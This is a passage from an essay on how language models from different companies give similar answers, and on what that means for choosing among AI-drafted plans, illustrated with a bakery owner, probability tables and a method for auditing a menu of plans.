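| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 85 |
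| GPT-4o, step by step | 152 |
| People, step by step | 184 |
| People, usual instructions | 196 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas and step by step | 240 |

Part of the gain may come from writing all ten ideas at once, since the plain sessions produced them one at a time. When the researchers kept the one-at-a-time format, adding the steps to the personas helped less. They also didn't test whether the ideas were feasible or useful, and a model can cover many combinations with products nobody wants.

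The ranking held for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-5.6 Sol's first ideas varied less than those of the older GPT-4o. First ideas from ten plain GPT-5.6 Sol sessions covered an average of 4.2 categories, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.3 for people. A single idea covers three categories, so those ten sessions began with almost the same product. Asking such a model again in a new chat is therefore a poor way to get variety.

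Terwiesch and colleagues found similar results for the student products, using GPT-4o and their own measure of variety. Random personas raised variety from 0.679 to 0.757, almost as high as the four-company pool. Random design constraints, such as a product that must fold flat into an envelope, raised it to 0.735. Giving GPT-4o a problem that a student had identified and asking for a different solution raised it to 0.739. Adding a random Shakespeare sonnet helped very little, so the added material seems to need some connection to the task.

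Asking GPT-4o to revise each of 100 ideas twice to make them bolder reduced their variety to 0.575, because many of the products gained similar features, especially scents. An instruction to be original can therefore create a new default. Specific constraints that differ between requests are less likely to do this, because they keep everyone from getting the same answer.

Results for lesson materials are less encouraging. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compared models with people on essay feedback and math problems. Asking for diverse answers lowered embedding similarity by 28% for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and by about 12% for open-weight models. Even with those prompts, the two commercial models' answers were more alike than people's, by 27% in embedding similarity and 66% in word sequences.

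### Sampling, prompting or training

Jiang and colleagues tried to reduce repetition by changing how tokens are sampled. They used min-p, which discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. If the fraction is 10% and the most likely token is "river" at 60%, min-p keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 6%. If the most likely token has a probability of only 5%, the cutoff drops to 0.5%, so min-p allows more choice when no token is much more likely than the others.

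At a temperature of 2, min-p reduced the most extreme repetition, but 81% of pairs of answers from the same model still had a similarity above 0.7, and 61% were above 0.8. An earlier version of the paper concluded that more general solutions had to come from training, so that users wouldn't have to intervene.

Schaeffer and colleagues objected that the failure of one sampling method isn't evidence about prompts, and that the paper hadn't tested any change to training. They also doubted that min-p was a fair test, because a reanalysis of human ratings collected by min-p's developers had found no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality, variety or the balance between them. If min-p doesn't increase variety, its failure here isn't informative.

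These objections are convincing. Jiang and colleagues take a more moderate position in the current version of their paper, calling sampling methods and other changes at the time of use an important part of the solution and training another crucial part. The remaining disagreement is mostly about who should make the answers more varied. Most users type a plain request and get the default answers. Training could change that default for everyone, but as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, a company could also add a better system prompt without asking users to do anything.

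Another option is to generate many answers and show the user a varied selection, but the selection can't include an idea that the model never wrote. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) tested such a method on ambiguous requests. On average, the generated answers contained at most 42% of the correct interpretations, and the selected answers contained about half of those.

Some recent training methods reward variety directly. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes DARLING, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards answers that are both good and different from one another. The researchers used it to train two Qwen3 base models and compared it with a standard method on competition mathematics. With DARLING, the larger model's chance of solving a problem in one try was 1.9 percentage points higher than with the standard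 method, and its chance of solving it at least once in 128 tries was 10.2 points higher. The extra variety included correct solutions that the standard method missed.

That result concerns repetition within one model and doesn't show whether models from different companies would become less alike. The effect would depend on how similar their answers were before training. If two models both always answered "river" and training made each choose equally often among the same ten metaphors, they would agree 10% of the time instead of always. If one had always answered "river" and the other "thief", the same training would raise their agreement from zero to 10%, even though the two models together would produce ten metaphors instead of two.

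Training for variety can also lower quality. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, supervised fine-tuning reduced embedding similarity by about 21%, but only 75% of the resulting comments were acceptable for accuracy or relevance. The gains from training also varied between tasks.

Mathematics avoids much of this problem because a program can check the answer and give no reward to a strange but wrong solution. A program can't check a business plan this way, so a reward model would probably grade it. Jiang and colleagues compared reward models with human ratings, 25 for each item, and found that the models matched people less well when answers were similar in quality but people's preferences differed. A reward model with this weakness could penalize an unusual plan that some business owners would have preferred.

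## What a menu of plans from several models offers the person choosing

A bakery owner could ask five companies' models for a plan, read the drafts and approve one. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Drexler proposed a larger version of this for work such as building a factory or developing a drug. A person gives the goal to several generative models, which write a range of plans. Other models compare and criticize the plans to help select one, and separate systems carry it out in small steps, with budgets, schedules and monitoring.

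Drexler calls this an open agency and offers it as an alternative to a single powerful AI agent that plans internally and acts on its own plans. People can read the plans that models write out and reject any that are badly explained. The design also depends on variety, because someone picking between near-copies has little real choice. Drexler assumes that generative models will supply this variety, since their output changes with the prompt and with random sampling. He also assumes that the critics will be independent of one another.

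### Why five plans may offer fewer than five choices

If models share default answers, the arrangement has a weakness, which takes four steps to state:

1. The person chooses only among the plans on the menu.
2. The models that draft the plans share defaults.
3. The menu therefore contains fewer real alternatives than plans.
4. Approving a plan therefore gives the person less influence over what happens than the length of the menu suggests.

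The evidence that choices depend on what the menu contains is decent but indirect. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave people 307 moral dilemmas with two options each, then added a compromise and an option that changed the terms of the conflict. People chose one of the added options about 60% of the time. But participants could only pick from a list, so the study doesn't show how often they would have thought of the compromise themselves.

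There is strong evidence that different models default to similar short answers, such as river metaphors and recommendations to differentiate. The evidence is weaker for complete plans, which those studies didn't compare.

If the models drafting the plans share defaults, the menu offers fewer distinct alternatives than it appears to, and only the size of the effect is in doubt. The conclusion about influence also assumes that a person's influence depends on how much the outcome would change if they chose differently. By that standard, a bakery owner whose five plans all propose custom cakes has almost no influence over the bakery's direction. But the owner can still refuse all five, a kind of influence the argument leaves out.

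### How often a menu contains no alternative

If each draft independently has a 0.8 probability of recommending the default action, and any other action counts as a real alternative, then a menu of five drafts has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of containing no alternative. For a menu of ten, the chance is 11% (0.8¹⁰).

The 0.8 is close to the share of river metaphors among the time metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, and time was one of their most concentrated topics. In the median category of the one-word census, the default's share was 58%. At that rate, the chance that independent drafts all use the default would be 7% for five drafts and 0.4% for ten.

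Independence is a reasonable assumption for drafts from separate chats, because each model samples its words separately. It's less reasonable to assume that every question and every model has the same default rate. In the table, the average rate is 80% in every row:

| Default rates | No alternative among five | No alternative among ten |
|---|---|---|
| 80% for every question and model | 33% | 11% |
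| 98% for half of the questions, 62% for the rest | 50% | 41% |
| 90% for four in five models, 40% for the fifth | 26% | 7% |

When the default rate varies between questions, a menu is more likely to lack an alternative, and extra drafts help much less. On a question with a 98% default rate, even a menu of ten drafts lacks an alternative 82% of the time. Variation between questions is probably the more realistic case, since the default's share in the census varied widely between categories. When the rate varies between models, a menu is more likely to include an alternative, so one unconventional model helps more than its effect on the average rate suggests.

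An alternative can also be a shared second choice, as mustard was after ketchup in Parikh's census. If plans followed a similar pattern, with 80% recommending the default and 90% of the rest recommending the same runner-up, those two actions would cover 98% of plans. About 90% of five-plan menus would contain no other action.

### How often every plan has the same flaw

Suppose each of five plans has a 20% chance of containing a particular flaw, such as overlooking that the bakery's lease ends next year. If the plans are independent, the chance that all five have the flaw is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

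Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that all five plans copy a single draw, and that otherwise they are independent. The probability becomes 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2⁵, or about 10%, which is over 300 times as high.

The average plan is equally good in both cases, with a 20% chance of the flaw, but the owner can learn less by comparing plans when there is a chance of copying. If some plans mention the end of the lease and others don't, an attentive reader may notice. Menus contain such a mix in 67% of cases when the flaws are independent, but in only 34% with the chance of copying.

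The 50% is invented, but it gives a correlation of 0.5 between the flaws of any two plans, which is about what researchers have found between models' errors on other tasks. Plans depend on rough estimates of costs and customers, so errors in estimation matter here. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on estimates of quantities. The typical errors of two models had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 when the researchers limited the influence of extreme cases. If the models' errors had been independent, averaging their estimates should have cut the bias by a factor of almost four, but it didn't cut the bias at all. So five plans that all predict forty cake orders a week may be little better evidence for that number than one plan.

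*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared somewhat more of their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

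Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. The more accurate models' mistakes were more alike, even though the researchers compared each model only with others of similar accuracy from different developers.

These results don't transfer directly to plans. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and a mistake in the answer key would make models that answered correctly appear to share an error. Both studies date from the first half of 2025, so they didn't test recent models. Still, the results make it hard to assume that plans from different companies' models have independent flaws.

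### The best plan on the menu sets the limit

How often two plans share a flaw doesn't determine how often all of them do. In the copying example, each plan has a 20% chance of being flawed, the correlation between plans is 0.5, and there is a 10% chance that all five are flawed. If the correlation instead arises because some tasks are riskier than others, the chance that all five are flawed can be about 6%, with the same flaw rate and correlation.

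*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proved this point in general and measured how often every model fails at once. All 67 models tested failed on the same 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems, while their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. That is only 17 problems (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%), and some of them may reflect a faulty answer key or strict grading. The rate of shared failure was 12.7% on graduate-level science questions in a free-response format, which is closer to how people request plans.

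If every model gets a problem wrong, no method of selecting one model's answer can get it right. Similarly, a person choosing a plan can't do better than the best one on the menu unless they edit it or combine it with another.

Sometimes at least one model gives the right answer, and the difficulty is choosing it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions. A majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, because the models that erred picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Multiple-choice questions make it more likely that at least one model is right, since a model can guess the answer, but it is much less likely to guess a good plan for a bakery.

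### Agreement as a sign of a good plan

The models may agree on a plan because it is good. How strongly their agreement supports the plan depends on how independent they are. Suppose custom cakes and coffee for commuters are equally likely to be the better plan for the bakery, and each model recommends the better one 80% of the time.

| What the owner sees | Chance that the recommended plan is better |
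|---|---|
| One draft | 80% |
| Five agreeing drafts, independent | 99.9% |
| Five agreeing drafts, 50% chance that all copy one draw | 85% |

Because the drafts may be copies, four more of them raise the owner's confidence only from 80% to 85%. The objection is still a good reason to take the shared plan seriously. But five versions of that plan amount to one recommendation, so the owner needs another way to test it, such as changing the facts in the prompt to see whether the advice changes.

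### When one good plan is enough

Someone who needs a workable plan quickly, such as an officer with a minute to decide, may gain more from one sound option than from a wide choice. The U.S. Air Force's *Human machine teaming in battle management* describes an experiment in which 97% of the plans from the best software, which wasn't necessarily a language model, were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes to produce theirs, and only 48% were viable.

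The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* describes an experiment in which machines generated 30 times as many options as teams of people did. Two vendors each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Those numbers alone don't show how many options differed in substance.

One good plan is enough when everyone would judge it by the same standard, but often not when the choice depends on what the person wants. An excellent plan for expanding a bakery is useless to an owner who would rather retire, and an owner who sees only expansion plans may not think to ask whether to retire instead. It's also hard to judge whether a plan would work if the reviewers overlook the same flaw as the drafters.

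### Small differences in long plans

Two plans can recommend the same main action and still lead to different results. The two coffee plans, for example, differed only on whether to renew the lease or close the shop if sales stayed low. Someone who counted only main actions would treat them as one plan and miss the difference that matters most to the owner.

This objection limits the argument to decisions on which the plans are the same. Five cake plans with budgets from $2,000 to $40,000 give the owner a real choice about how much to risk, but not about whether to sell cakes. The owner also has to find the differences, which is harder in five long, similar documents than in short ones.

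### Rejecting the menu or asking for more

An owner who dislikes the menu can easily ask for more drafts. If 80% of drafts propose custom cakes, it takes five drafts on average to get a different plan, and five more drafts have a 67% chance of including one. If 98% do, it takes 50 drafts on average, and the chance falls to 10%. Ruling out custom cakes in the prompt would be quicker, although the models may then all propose the same second choice.

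Refusing a plan can also prevent harm when no better plan is available. Drexler's proposal relies heavily on this kind of control. People can stop or revise the work between small steps and limit its time and budget. These safeguards would work even if every plan on the menu were the same, as long as the people or systems monitoring the work could recognize a problem.

The argument remains strongest for a person who doesn't know that anything is missing. The owner would easily notice if all five plans were identical, but five cake plans with different titles, layouts and opening paragraphs could easily pass for a full set of options, and the owner would have no reason to ask for more.

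### Filtering plans before a person sees them

Few people would read 300 options, so software will often make a shortlist first. The choice of filter can matter more than the number of drafts. Suppose models write 20 plans for the bakery, of which 16 recommend cakes and four recommend something else:

- Showing five plans at random leaves out all four alternatives 28% of the time.
- Showing the five highest-scoring plans leaves them out every time if the scoring model rates cakes above everything else.
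- Grouping the plans by main action and showing the best one from each group always includes an alternative.

*The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) reports that people's choices become less distinctive and less diverse when AI agents choose for them. Some of its prompts asked a model to recommend items from a list of 150, so a shortlist that a model picks from a long list may still lack variety.

Filters also work less well on questions of taste. Jiang and colleagues tested six reward models, 56 language models and four AI judges, which are models prompted to grade answers. All three groups matched the average human rating less well on answers that people disagreed about and on answers of similar quality. The researchers had collected 31,250 human ratings, 25 per item, made up of 18,750 scores for single answers and 12,500 comparisons between two answers.

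Part of this drop may be a statistical effect. When the average ratings of a group of answers are close together, any judge has little difference to detect, so correlations tend to fall. The same could happen with disputed answers if their averages cluster in the middle of the scale. The study therefore doesn't prove that AI judges are especially weak on disputed answers, but it suggests that an AI ranking is least useful when sensible people would make different choices, which is when the person should see the alternatives.

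Research proposals are closer to plans. Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (*Beyond Better Ideas*, 2026) had people and four AI judges rank 70 one-page proposals by student teams, grouped under 20 research questions. The AI judges' top choice matched the human panel's on 30% to 60% of the questions, depending on the model. Individual human reviewers matched it on 70%, though that figure may be slightly inflated if each reviewer's own ranking counted toward the panel's. With an average of 3.5 proposals per question, random picks would match nearly 30% of the time, so the weakest judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, did about as well as chance. Keeping two or three of an AI judge's top choices would have been safer than keeping only the first, which would often have excluded the panel's favorite.

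### AI judges that favor AI-written options

Adding a human plan to the drafts may achieve little if a filter favors AI-written plans. In the same study, GPT-4.1 scored proposals written with AI help 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale than proposals by all-human teams, while the human panel's average scores for the two groups were the same. The two kinds of team mostly worked on different questions, so the cause isn't certain.

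Choi and colleagues found a much larger gap. In their study, people wrote the added options for some dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the others.

| Who chose | Picked an added option written by people | Picked an added option written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 62% |
| 15 language models | 41% | 82% |

The models that didn't come from OpenAI showed nearly the same gap as GPT-5, so a model recognizing its own writing can't fully explain it. The gap may partly reflect quality, because the researchers filtered GPT-5's options and mostly checked the human ones for completeness. The two kinds of options also came from different dilemmas. But people chose both kinds about equally often, so a model that made the shortlist could have removed many human options that people would have picked.

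Goel and colleagues found a related bias in grading when they had nine AI judges mark answers by 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from the more accurate Llama-3.1-70B. A judge that shares a drafter's error about commuters or cakes will presumably pass a plan based on it.

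Using several judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers with a known better one. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers express the loss of information as an effective number of judges:

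effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Adding three Gemini models brought the total to six judges with an average correlation of 0.44, which is equivalent to 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.44), or about 1.9, independent judges.

Adding five weaker open-weight judges raised the effective number to 3.8. But a judge with different errors is useful only if it doesn't make too many, and the majority vote of all eleven was right slightly less often (91.5%) than the vote of the original three (93.3%).

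When several AI models filter plans in turn, an unusual plan that one rejects may also have a poor chance with the next. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so not all of the rejections were mistakes.

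A safer filter would remove only plans with a clear defect, such as exceeding the budget. It would then keep one plan for each main action and list each rejected action in one line, so the person could ask to see it.

### Auditing a menu

A person can check how varied a menu is by reducing each plan to its goal, main action, key assumption and main risk, and then counting the distinct combinations. The key assumption is the one most likely to make the plan fail if it's wrong. The person can also compare the menu with doing nothing and with a plan by someone who has relevant experience.

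In an invented menu for the bakery, the first three plans were titled "Recovery roadmap", "The cake studio relaunch" and "Own the celebration market", and they looked quite different on the page.

| Source | Goal | Main action | Key assumption | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | raise the shop's sales | cakes to order | families will pay for custom cakes | too few orders to cover new equipment |
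| Model 2 | raise the shop's sales | cakes to order | families will pay for custom cakes | too few orders to cover new equipment |
| Model 3 | raise the shop's sales | cakes to order | families will pay for custom cakes | too few orders to cover new equipment |
| Model 4 | raise the shop's sales | cakes to order | hotels will sign contracts | losing one hotel loses most of the income |
| Model 5 | raise the shop's sales | coffee for commuters | commuters will stop on their way | early shifts cost more than they bring in |
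| Another baker | protect the owner's savings | close the counter and supply cafés | cafés will pay enough per loaf | profit per loaf is too small |
| Do nothing | avoid new spending | carry on as before | sales have stopped falling | the savings run out |

The five model plans contain three distinct combinations, two main actions and one goal. Because three plans share a combination, the effective number of combinations is about 2.6. The effective number of main actions is 1.6. Two of the five plans have a combination that no other plan has, which suggests roughly a 40% chance that a sixth plan would have a new one. With so few plans, this estimate is a very rough guide to whether another plan is worth requesting.

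All five models' plans kept the shop open to customers, so the count couldn't reveal this shared assumption. The other baker's plan reveals it by giving the owner a goal that was missing from the menu. One human plan doesn't show that people are more varied than models, and another baker might have suggested cakes too. The baker should write the plan without AI and before seeing the other drafts, which could influence it.

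The option of doing nothing gives the owner a baseline for judging the other plans. If sales have already leveled off, the owner may not need a new oven, but a menu without this option would make spending money look like the only choice.

The number of different plans depends on how finely the person divides them. "Families will pay for custom cakes" and "parents will pay for birthday cakes" are probably the same assumption, while families and hotels are different customers with different risks. A useful rule is to separate two plans only if the owner would act differently or could lose money for a different reason. Two people can label the plans separately and then discuss the labels they disagree on. A model can draft the table, but it may overlook the same assumptions as the models that wrote the plans.

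The audit also shows that three of the five plans fail if families won't pay for custom cakes. The owner could test this outside the models by offering a few cakes and asking for deposits before buying any equipment. To get a wider menu, the owner could ask for plans that don't involve cakes or coffee, or for plans that put the savings first.
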